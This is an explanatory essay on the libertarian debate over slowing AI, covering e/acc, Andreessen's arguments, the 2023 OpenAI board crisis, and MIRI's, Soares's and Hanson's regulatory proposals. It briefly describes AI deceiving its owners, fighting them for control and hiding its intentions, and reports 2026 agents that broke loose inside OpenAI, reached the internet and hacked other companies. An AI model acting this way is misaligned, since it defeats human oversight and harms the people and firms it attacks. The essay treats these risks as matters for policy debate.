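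The statement made it hard to dismiss the fear of extinction as the worry of a few bloggers. It also gave opponents new grounds for criticism, because several of the people warning of extinction were now the ones building AI, and some of them were asking for rules that a small competitor might be unable to afford. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the established firms they were meant to restrain.

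### Andreessen and the e/acc label

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, answered a week later. Through the firm, he was an investor in the technology he was defending. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, he argued that AI would improve almost everything people care about and that the fear of extinction was irrational. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 16 October extended the argument to technology and markets in general.

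Andreessen's manifesto formalized a view that was already popular among technology executives and on Twitter, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Many who held this view called themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism", and wanted people to build AI as fast as possible. Andreessen listed one of their leaders, who posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos", among the manifesto's patron saints of techno-optimism.

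The movement predates both the pause letter and ChatGPT. Studio Dirt dates the movement's main texts on Substack to July 2022, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. In 2023 its members found an audience and an opponent. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, judged that they were clearer about what they opposed, AI safety and effective altruism, than about what they wanted. Effective altruism was an easy target that year because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was on trial for fraud.

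The New Atlantis lists several prominent sympathisers besides Andreessen, among them Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator as Altman had before him, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some added "e/acc" to their names online, but this takes no effort and may be partly a joke, so it is weak evidence of how many people believed the doctrine. Still, these sympathisers decide which companies get money, so the movement could have influence without many members. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which gave opponents of regulation an actual government measure to attack.

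### Five days at OpenAI

The dispute seemed to come to a head in November at OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit, and although it set up a profit-making business in 2019 to raise capital, the non-profit's board still controlled both. The independent directors held no shares, and the whole board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. In principle, the board could dismiss a chief executive even if every investor wanted to keep him.

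The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chairman, worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI, and McCauley had been on the board of one of the movement's main charities. At a dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the crisis, Thiel warned Altman about the movement's influence inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder, which drew on Hagey's biography of Altman, Thiel said Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

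On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They appointed Murati in his place and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day.

The directors' silence hurt them. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not fired Altman over misconduct or anything to do with finances, safety or security. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board (Fortune, 2023). By then Altman and Brockman were describing a new AI company to investors. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard that the two men were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

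The executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled the exchange under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). As he remembered it, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and she put it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure these were not among them.

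The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was not keen, and the merger did not happen. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

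That offer made the staff's next threat believable. About 738 employees, nearly the whole staff, wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed the letter and publicly said he regretted his part. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

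According to an account excerpted on Slashdot, the staff revolted because the board had never made its reasons clear, employees feared that the company would fail before it came close to its potential, and some were about to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Each of these reasons would have been enough to turn many people against the directors, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

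### Was it a safety revolt?

At the time, many people saw the firing as a fight between caution and speed. The programmer Willison (2023) thought that early reporting in *The Atlantic* by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported this theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* emphasized a director's "deep ties" to effective altruism and the power of money to overcome a board. Supporters of e/acc told almost the same story with the heroes and villains reversed, saying that a few believers in doom had nearly wrecked the most successful AI company in the world.

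Evidence that has come out since then points mainly to a different cause. Much of it comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their charitable mission and went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

The complaint against Altman started with his own executives. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year before the vote. The independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send Altman a copy because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

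Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully.

The directors gave similar explanations. Toner testified that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley told the court of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled that the board had been extremely concerned in 2022 when the company released ChatGPT without properly informing it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one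 of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

Two statements made long before the trial agree with this. When Shear took over, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the removal followed a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

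None of this proves that Altman lied, and he denied it at the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The memo also had serious weaknesses. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for claims about other people without asking them, and said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. He described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. Almost every witness had a stake in the result. Musk's company competes with OpenAI, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies.

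The theory of a plot by effective altruists fits the evidence poorly. OpenAI's lawyer tried to suggest one when she questioned Sutskever by tracing connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Holden Karnofsky, and then to his wife, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The connections are real, but Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, was not Toner's ally. He thought an article she published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called the plot a false story spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI.

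Thiel was right that there would be trouble, but he expected it to come from staff under Yudkowsky's influence, and nearly all the staff backed Altman after he was fired on the Friday. Belief in extinction risk did not decide who took which side either, since Altman, Sutskever and Murati had all signed the statement in May.

Safety still mattered, because it was one of the subjects on which the directors needed honest answers. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the company's lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone before that board. David Schizer, an expert on charities whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that if Altman had skipped the review and misled people about it, no board of directors could accept that, even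 if the model turned out to be harmless. McCauley said that the stakes for safety were about to rise. A director who expects the product to become extremely dangerous has more reason to dismiss a chief executive she can't trust, even if doing so puts the company at risk.

Most likely, the directors fired Altman because they no longer believed him, and their view of AI made this seem urgent. That view may also explain why they approached Anthropic, and why Toner could contemplate the end of OpenAI so calmly. An ordinary company's board would probably have been more afraid of destroying the company than of keeping a chief executive it distrusted.

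The outcome mattered more to the wider dispute than the cause did. People worried about AI had hoped that a carefully designed company could restrain itself, but OpenAI's directors had used their main power and lost within five days. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she feared the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. After November it was harder to argue that company boards made government rules unnecessary. Critics of AI safety advocates concluded instead that people who feared AI could not be trusted with power over it, and the board's failure to explain itself made that easier to claim.

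### Forbes names "Beff Jezos"

On 27 November Vitalik Buterin, one of MIRI's largest donors, published an essay that sought a position between the two camps. Four days later, Emily Baker-White's *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* in Forbes identified the accelerationists' best-known writer, the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In 2022 Verdon had founded Extropic, an AI hardware company whose name recalls More and Bell's magazine.

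Forbes matched details that "Jezos" gave about himself to public facts about Verdon, then had a forensic specialist, Catalin Grigoras, compare recordings of the two voices. By his calculation, Verdon was 2,954,870 times likelier than anyone else to be the person speaking as "Jezos" in one of the recordings. That figure is more exact than a voice comparison can be, but Verdon confirmed in an interview that he was "Jezos".

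Forbes said his growing influence justified naming him. His admirers were furious. Pirate Wires (2023), a publication run by Mike Solana of Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund, accused the magazine of exposing a man against his wishes and of interviewing him while he was in extreme distress. The technology industry's existing dislike of the press probably contributed to the reaction, but anonymity also had a long history in this circle. People in it had designed electronic cash and private contracts partly so that nobody could watch them.

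Verdon was milder than his character. He told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the algorithms rewarded the intensity of his posts. He had about 67,000 followers at the time. The day after the article appeared, he posted a photograph under his own name.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky had advised his readers to face defeat with dignity, and few of them were campaigning for any law. By December 2023 he was calling for an international ban, the Future of Life Institute wanted regulators and licences, and the chief executives of the leading laboratories had signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. People who thought all this was a disastrous mistake now had a name for themselves, a manifesto, and the support of an investor whose firm managed tens of billions of dollars.

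## The libertarian case for restricting AI development

Libertarians who wanted governments to stop AI companies had to explain why AI was different from medicines, taxis and nearly everything else. Some argued from consequences and others from rights, the same two starting points Bell had found in Friedman and Rothbard.

### When delay is the aim

Libertarians like Friedman oppose most regulation because of its effects. Rules make it more expensive to run a business or do research, which slows growth and technical progress, and this harm often outweighs the benefits. In 2023 some libertarians on LessWrong pointed out that this objection assumes that progress is good. Someone who expects AI research to end in a machine that kills everyone would want regulation because it slows the research.

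The argument requires very little faith in government. Its supporters expected officials to be about as slow as usual, which would give researchers more time. An agency as slow as the FDA that More described could presumably delay AI models too. Supporters did not expect officials to solve alignment, or a mandatory test to catch a superintelligence that was hiding its intentions.

The argument can work even if regulation usually backfires. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of surviving without regulation, and that regulation halves this chance nine times out of ten but raises it to 30% the tenth time. The average chance with regulation is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, nearly double. If humanity instead starts with an 80% chance, and regulation lowers it to 70% nine times out of ten and raises it to 95% the tenth time, the average falls to 72.5%. Two people with equally low opinions of government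 can therefore disagree about whether to involve it if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Libertarians who ask for AI rules seem gloomier than other people who ask for them. This may be because people who dislike regulation need a stronger reason to request it, so only the most frightened libertarians do.

Extra time helps only if people use it. One critic of the argument said he would rather have ten million researchers working on alignment for 30 years than ten researchers working for 3,000. He thought stopping chip production for a year in 2003 would have done almost nothing for alignment. He particularly disliked the pause letter's plan to stop training large models. He expected that algorithms would keep improving during the pause, companies would prepare to train much bigger models on the day it ended, and safety researchers would have no stronger systems to test their ideas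 on.

These are good reasons to doubt a six-month pause. They are weaker objections to Yudkowsky's plan, which had no end date and would lower its limit on computing power as algorithms improved. He also hoped people would use the time to make humans more intelligent, which does not require stronger AI models.

### Yudkowsky's exception

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of how the ban fits his politics in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) still calls himself one of the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. He sorts dangerous products by whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is normally between them and the company. If it can kill people nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries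 should try different laws and let people choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to negotiate a treaty.

A superintelligence belongs in the last group. Nobody can escape it by moving to a city without data centres, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be just as deadly. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks partial measures achieve very little. If a government shut down 5% of AI research, it would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the victims. He also uses this argument against private violence, since others would take over the work if someone killed a researcher or ruined a company.

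Yudkowsky admits that a treaty rests on force. In notes added to his 2023 article in TIME, he wrote that he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that the ban was not worth it. In 2026 he added that lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules and avoid it. One reader agreed that predictable punishment is preferable but denied that this was a reason to trust states, which often apply their own rules capriciously. That is a fair objection to a general defence of the state, but Yudkowsky's case depends on the narrower claim that a ban must be enforced in every country to work, and at present only an alliance of states could do that.

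Yudkowsky's opinion of politicians has also improved. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked what he thought of it, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a limit on GPU exports. He was amazed that he might have had any influence, because he had learned from "angry libertarian literature" to expect less. His 2001 case against regulation depended on a low estimate of what governments could do, so this change matters as much as his fear of AI.

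### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, made a rights-based argument for restricting AI in 2023. His example was a neighbour whose factory covers a child's home in lead dust. Many libertarians would say the neighbour should pay for the damage, which economists call "internalising" an externality (a cost that falls on outsiders). If the damage might exceed everything the neighbour owns, he should also have to buy insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profit if all goes well, and other people bear the loss if it doesn't. Soares considers this a form of theft and thinks AI companies are committing it against everyone alive.

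Ordinary insurance would not help, because insurers would never have to pay out after the end of the world and could sell such policies cheaply. Soares therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a company would have to pay every person it endangered before it was allowed to take the risk. A company that made its product safer would pay less, and one that could not afford the payments would have to stop.

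Under Soares's proposal, a commenter worked out what the industry might owe:

1. Forecasters with good records had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 0.38%.
2. The commenter valued the world at twenty years of its output. At roughly $100 trillion a year, that is $2,000 trillion.
3. The expected loss is 0.38% of this, or $7.6 trillion.
4. Spread over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the bill is about $99 billion a year, which the commenter rounded to $100 billion.

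Divided among 8 billion people, this comes to about $12 each per year. The commenter called the valuation a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. Yet the method also gives results that look absurdly high, since anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

The result depends almost entirely on the first step. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement. At even odds, the expected loss is $1,000 trillion, or $100 trillion a year over ten years, which equals everything the world produces. Apocalypse insurance at that price would amount to a ban, whereas the forecasters' estimate implies a heavy tax that the largest technology companies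 could perhaps pay between them.

The commenter also found a loophole in Soares's provision that companies could borrow against their future success. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest could offer to keep only 9%. On paper the extra 1% is worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the company would go on as before. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified. He had meant to establish the principle that people who risk others' lives without being able to pay for the risk are stealing, and he doubted that the world could run such a scheme.

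For that reason he asked governments to shut down advanced AI development, though he did not prefer government intervention or expect it to work. He had spent years on technical research partly because he expected so little from governments, and he turned to them when the research failed.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a worldwide pause but objects to campaigns that focus on getting individual companies to stop.

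### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to discourage dangerous AI without a ban. He doubts that an AI will soon improve itself so fast that it overwhelms its owners, a scenario known in slang as "foom", but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if he was wrong and do little harm if he was right. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson (2023) reasoned that a complete catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more near misses, in which an AI deceives its owners but gets caught, or escapes but can do only limited damage. If near misses are expensive, companies will try to prevent them, which will also make the catastrophe less likely.

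In most accidents, such as car crashes, people have to pay only if they were careless. For unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite and pet tigers, courts impose strict liability, which means that the owner pays however careful he was. Hanson wanted strict liability for certain harms caused through AI, compulsory insurance, and extra damages set by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the company owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier greater than one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

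- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2, and an AI does $10 million of damage. The company owes $11 million if none of the conditions are present, $88 million if three are, and $2.8 billion if all eight are. Because of M, even an accident that did almost no damage would cost the company $256 million if all eight conditions applied.

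This proposal is the closest of all to the liability that More wanted in place of FDA approval. It still requires a form of prior approval, because a company could not operate without finding an insurer. But the decision belongs to the insurer, which loses money if it judges badly. Unlike the officials More criticised, an insurer also loses money by being too cautious, because it earns nothing from customers it turns away.

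Yudkowsky said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". The blog Bayesian Investor was also cautiously favourable. In a post also called *Foom Liability* (2023), the blogger first thought the scheme was a near-total ban on AGI, then decided it would probably be better than one. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guessed this would give them about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can pay for human extinction. He thought the most likely result, at 55%, was a ban that companies partly evaded and that gave researchers one to five more years. He gave the scheme only a 5% chance of an important safety benefit but still thought it worthwhile.

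Hanson's plan depends on near misses coming first. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might hide its thinking until it was ready to win, so there might be no near miss to fine anyone for. Events in 2026 give Hanson some support. Looking back on the year since their book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. Those agents were far from superintelligent, so the episode shows that near misses can happen before superintelligence, but not that superintelligence itself will come with one.

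### Libertarian objections

Insurers calculate premiums for car crashes from thousands of earlier crashes, but they have no such record for human extinction, and there is no agreed estimate of its probability. Soares hoped that large betting markets might supply one, but that is doubtful because nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction. Hanson's formula avoids most of this problem, since a court needs to know only what harm occurred and how. Legislators considering a ban would still have to judge whether the danger was serious enough before acting.

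Some libertarians objected that anyone who wants to control other people can call his complaint an externality. For example, people have claimed that homosexuality brings divine punishment on a city, and that eating hamburgers ruins the climate. Soares's defenders answered that some externalities are real, and that polluters and litterers should pay for them, but that the claim about divine punishment is false. A free society therefore needs some trusted way to settle questions of fact, such as courts. This answer is reasonable for pollution, which can be measured, but nobody has settled the factual question about AI.

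Rothbard would probably have rejected Soares's argument. In *The Ethics of Liberty* he insisted that people may use force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct", because vague future threats can excuse any tyranny. One reply is that if a man stacks dynamite on his own land, right beside a neighbour's house, few people think the neighbour must wait for him to light the fuse. Even if someone building a nuclear reactor at home means no harm, the people next door may stop him if a reasonable person would expect a disaster. Respected private inspectors could certify his precautions, much as Bell's private courts were meant to settle disputes without a state.

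The dynamite example shows that Rothbard's rule is too strict, but it does not show that a better rule would restrict AI. Everyone agrees about what dynamite does, whereas reasonable people who have studied AI disagree about whether it could kill everyone. A test based on what a reasonable person would believe therefore gives no clear answer about AI.

Official discretion is a more practical worry. Unlike a law against theft, a charge for risk punishes people for harm an official thinks they may cause, and an official with that power can use it against any unpopular activity. Hanson's scheme limits this danger better than the others because lawmakers would fix M and F beforehand, but courts would still have to decide whether an AI's values had "changed greatly". Another critic added that voters have little reason to study policy, since each of them does all the work of studying it and gets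 a tiny share of the benefit. Democratic governments therefore suffer from the same kind of failure they are supposed to correct in markets.

Money cannot compensate the dead, and Soares's advance payments only partly solve this problem. The payments would buy people's consent, and some people would refuse any amount. One commenter said he would accept a 16% risk of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Since a company would need everyone's consent, a single rich person could stop it. Soares might accept this, because he thinks the companies should stop anyway. But requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable as a general rule. Aeroplanes, for example, could not fly over anyone who objected.

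The rights-based case also doesn't cover a future in which AI systems never attack anyone. They might become better than people at every job, outbid them for land and energy, and leave them with nothing. Libertarians normally see no injustice in losing to a better competitor, so those who fear this outcome need another reason to oppose it. Some commenters answered that people could live on their investments, or that everyone could receive a share of the universe before the competition began. Others expected machines to persuade people to sell their shares cheaply.

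### What MIRI asks for now

In 2024 MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book has three explicit premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost certainly want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book became a bestseller, and both Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon praised it.

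Not all libertarians accepted the argument for delay. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, Chilson (2026) complained that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead. If he is right about the danger, the argument fails, because it gives libertarians no reason to slow a technology that is merely disruptive.

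MIRI also drafted the treaty that its leaders wanted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using present AI systems that are safe. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model and by the number of chips in one cluster:

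| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve it and can pause it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | The chips must move to a monitored site |

The pause letter would have stopped the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The treaty's ceiling is less than a tenth of that. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

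The draft reaches further than Yudkowsky suggests. He describes the ban as a small addition to the list of things people must not do, since hardly anyone wants to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. But sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The limits on research would also stop some scientists from sharing what they discover, which any libertarian would consider a serious harm even if no one ever launched a missile.

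In other respects the plan suits libertarians better than its rivals do. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Yudkowsky says he thinks OpenAI's management is worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's staff are better, but he wants the law to treat all the companies alike. A ban on everyone wouldn't favour established firms over small competitors that can't afford a licence, as the agency Altman requested in 2023 would. This advantage is incomplete, because inspectors could still authorise special training runs for medicine or safety. MIRI also doesn't want the state to build advanced AI itself. MIRI (2025) argued that if governments banned all other projects and put a single international one under tight control, "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die".

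MIRI does not expect countries to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking chips and warning each other about large training runs, then negotiate limits that each can verify. In the United States, the MIRI Technical Governance Team welcomed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. By the autumn of 2026 MIRI could also cite calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

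That November MIRI began an advertising campaign in cinemas and on the streets of New York. Its chief executive said that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence, which is Soares's argument about consent without the part about insurance. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign's film would persuade newcomers, because the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone.

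## The case against slowing AI: Andreessen, effective accelerationism and Thiel

Opponents of slowing AI gave several reasons, some of which contradict each other. Marc Andreessen saw AI as a tool that people would own and control. The founders of effective accelerationism expected it to carry intelligence beyond humanity and were content with that. Peter Thiel expected less of AI than they did, but he feared a government strong enough to stop it more than he feared AI itself.

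### Andreessen on markets and innovation

Andreessen said he wrote his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023). The essay considered five fears: that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse, or help bad people do bad things (Andreessen, 2023). He accepted only the last, and thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He was more worried that China would dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling people. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use, to build AI as fast as they could.

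Andreessen supplied most of the economics that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which relied on Friedrich Hayek, as More had in 1996. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of buyers use less tin without needing to know why. No planner could collect everything those buyers know about their own needs. By the same reasoning, no agency can tell in advance which uses of an AI model will prove valuable, so the people closest to each use should be free to experiment. Andreessen also cited David Friedman, one of Bell's two theorists, for the view that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. He argued that an economy has to run on money because love doesn't extend to strangers and force has failed.

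This is a good argument against letting officials choose which AI products people may buy, but a weaker one against limiting a danger to outsiders. A laboratory pays for its chips, electricity and engineers but not for the risk it imposes on strangers, so the price of its product doesn't reflect that risk. Hayek himself accepted rules against poisonous substances in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), and admitted that prices fail to account for factory smoke. Markets also improve by letting bad ideas fail, which works only if people survive the failures.

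Andreessen also argued that most of the benefit from new technology goes to people other than its creators. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and buyers get most of the gain. Andreessen rounded the figure to 2% and called innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". If a company makes $1 billion from a new AI system, then on Nordhaus's average other people gain about $44 billion, so a law that stops the company mostly hurts other people. Andreessen used similar reasoning against the fear that a few owners would keep AI for themselves. He argued that the owners would make more money by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars.

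Nordhaus's figure is an average over ordinary innovations, and the productivity statistics behind it don't subtract harm to bystanders. A company that takes a 1% risk of killing 8 billion people causes 80 million deaths in expectation, hardly any of them among its staff and shareholders. If developers invent too little because most of the benefit goes to other people, they will also take too little care when other people bear most of the danger.

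### Comparative advantage and jobs

Andreessen denied that AI could cause lasting unemployment. He thought people who fear this assume there is a fixed amount of work to share out, an error economists call the lump of labour fallacy. When machines make goods more cheaply, buyers have money left over and spend it on other things, which creates new jobs. He also used David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything.

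Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or design 10 gardens, while a person can write 2 reports or design 1 garden. The AI is better at both. But to design a garden, the AI gives up 10 reports it could have written, while the person gives up only 2. If the person designs a garden and exchanges it for 5 reports, both are better off than if they had worked alone. Andreessen concluded that in a properly free market comparative advantage guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

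Ricardo's principle does imply that some trade will be worth making, but not that the person will earn enough from it to live on. In the example, nobody would pay a person more to design a garden than the AI would cost. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, it can design a garden for 10 cents, so the person can earn no more than 10 cents an hour. As companies run more copies of the AI and its price falls, the most the person can earn falls too.

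Andreessen argued that if machines replaced all existing labour, productivity would rise so fast that prices would drop almost to zero, and 10 cents might buy a great deal. That is plausible for reports and software, but less so for land and energy, because the machines would also need them and people could be outbid. The usual remedy would be to give everyone an income from the machines' output, but in the manifesto Andreessen rejected a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals" kept by the state. He also welcomed welfare for the vulnerable there, so he may have objected only to paying everybody.

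The whole argument also assumes, as Forste did on the Extropians list in 1996, that people who trade must respect each other's property. But a machine that could take what it wanted would not need to buy gardens from anyone.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and his harshest charge was that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". He expected AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. His argument is More's complaint about the FDA on a larger scale, since nobody can name the patients a delayed cure would have saved.

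Libertarians usually distinguish between killing people and failing to save them. Andreessen could still call slowing AI "murder" because he was objecting to governments that prevent a willing inventor from helping a willing patient, which is more like barring the door of a hospital than walking past an injured man. But the charge commits him to judging developers by the same standard. If it is murder to withhold a machine that would have saved people, it can hardly be innocent to release one that kills them. Whether slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevented then depends on the probability of disaster and the length of the delay, and Andreessen gave no figure for either.

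### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory to explain why so many people wanted rules for AI. Yandle noticed that two groups support laws against selling alcohol. Baptists think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers make money when legal shops close, so politicians can serve the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists.

In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if licences kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. The largest banks then grew larger. He added that some apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities, charities and the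 media paid them to warn about AI. He compared the rest to an apocalyptic cult that expects disaster and a purified world afterwards.

The theory fits Altman's request for a licensing agency, made three weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared. It fits Yudkowsky's proposal badly, because no established AI company would profit from a ban that shut down its own training runs. The theory also applies to people who oppose regulation. An investor in AI companies gains if governments leave those companies alone, and might believe as sincerely as any Baptist that this is best for everyone.

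Andreessen admitted that identifying people's motives was not enough and promised to consider their arguments on the merits. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, thought Andreessen had not kept this promise on whether AI might kill everyone. Jacobs found that idea implausible, but he complained that calling its believers a cult did not refute it. He also checked the source Andreessen linked for the claim about people paid to attack AI, a Stanford report whose researchers, as Jacobs read it, had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

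### Can a machine have goals?

Andreessen gave one direct argument against the fear that AI will cause human extinction, which he called a "category error". He argued that evolution shaped animals over billions of years to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals, does not want to kill anyone, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

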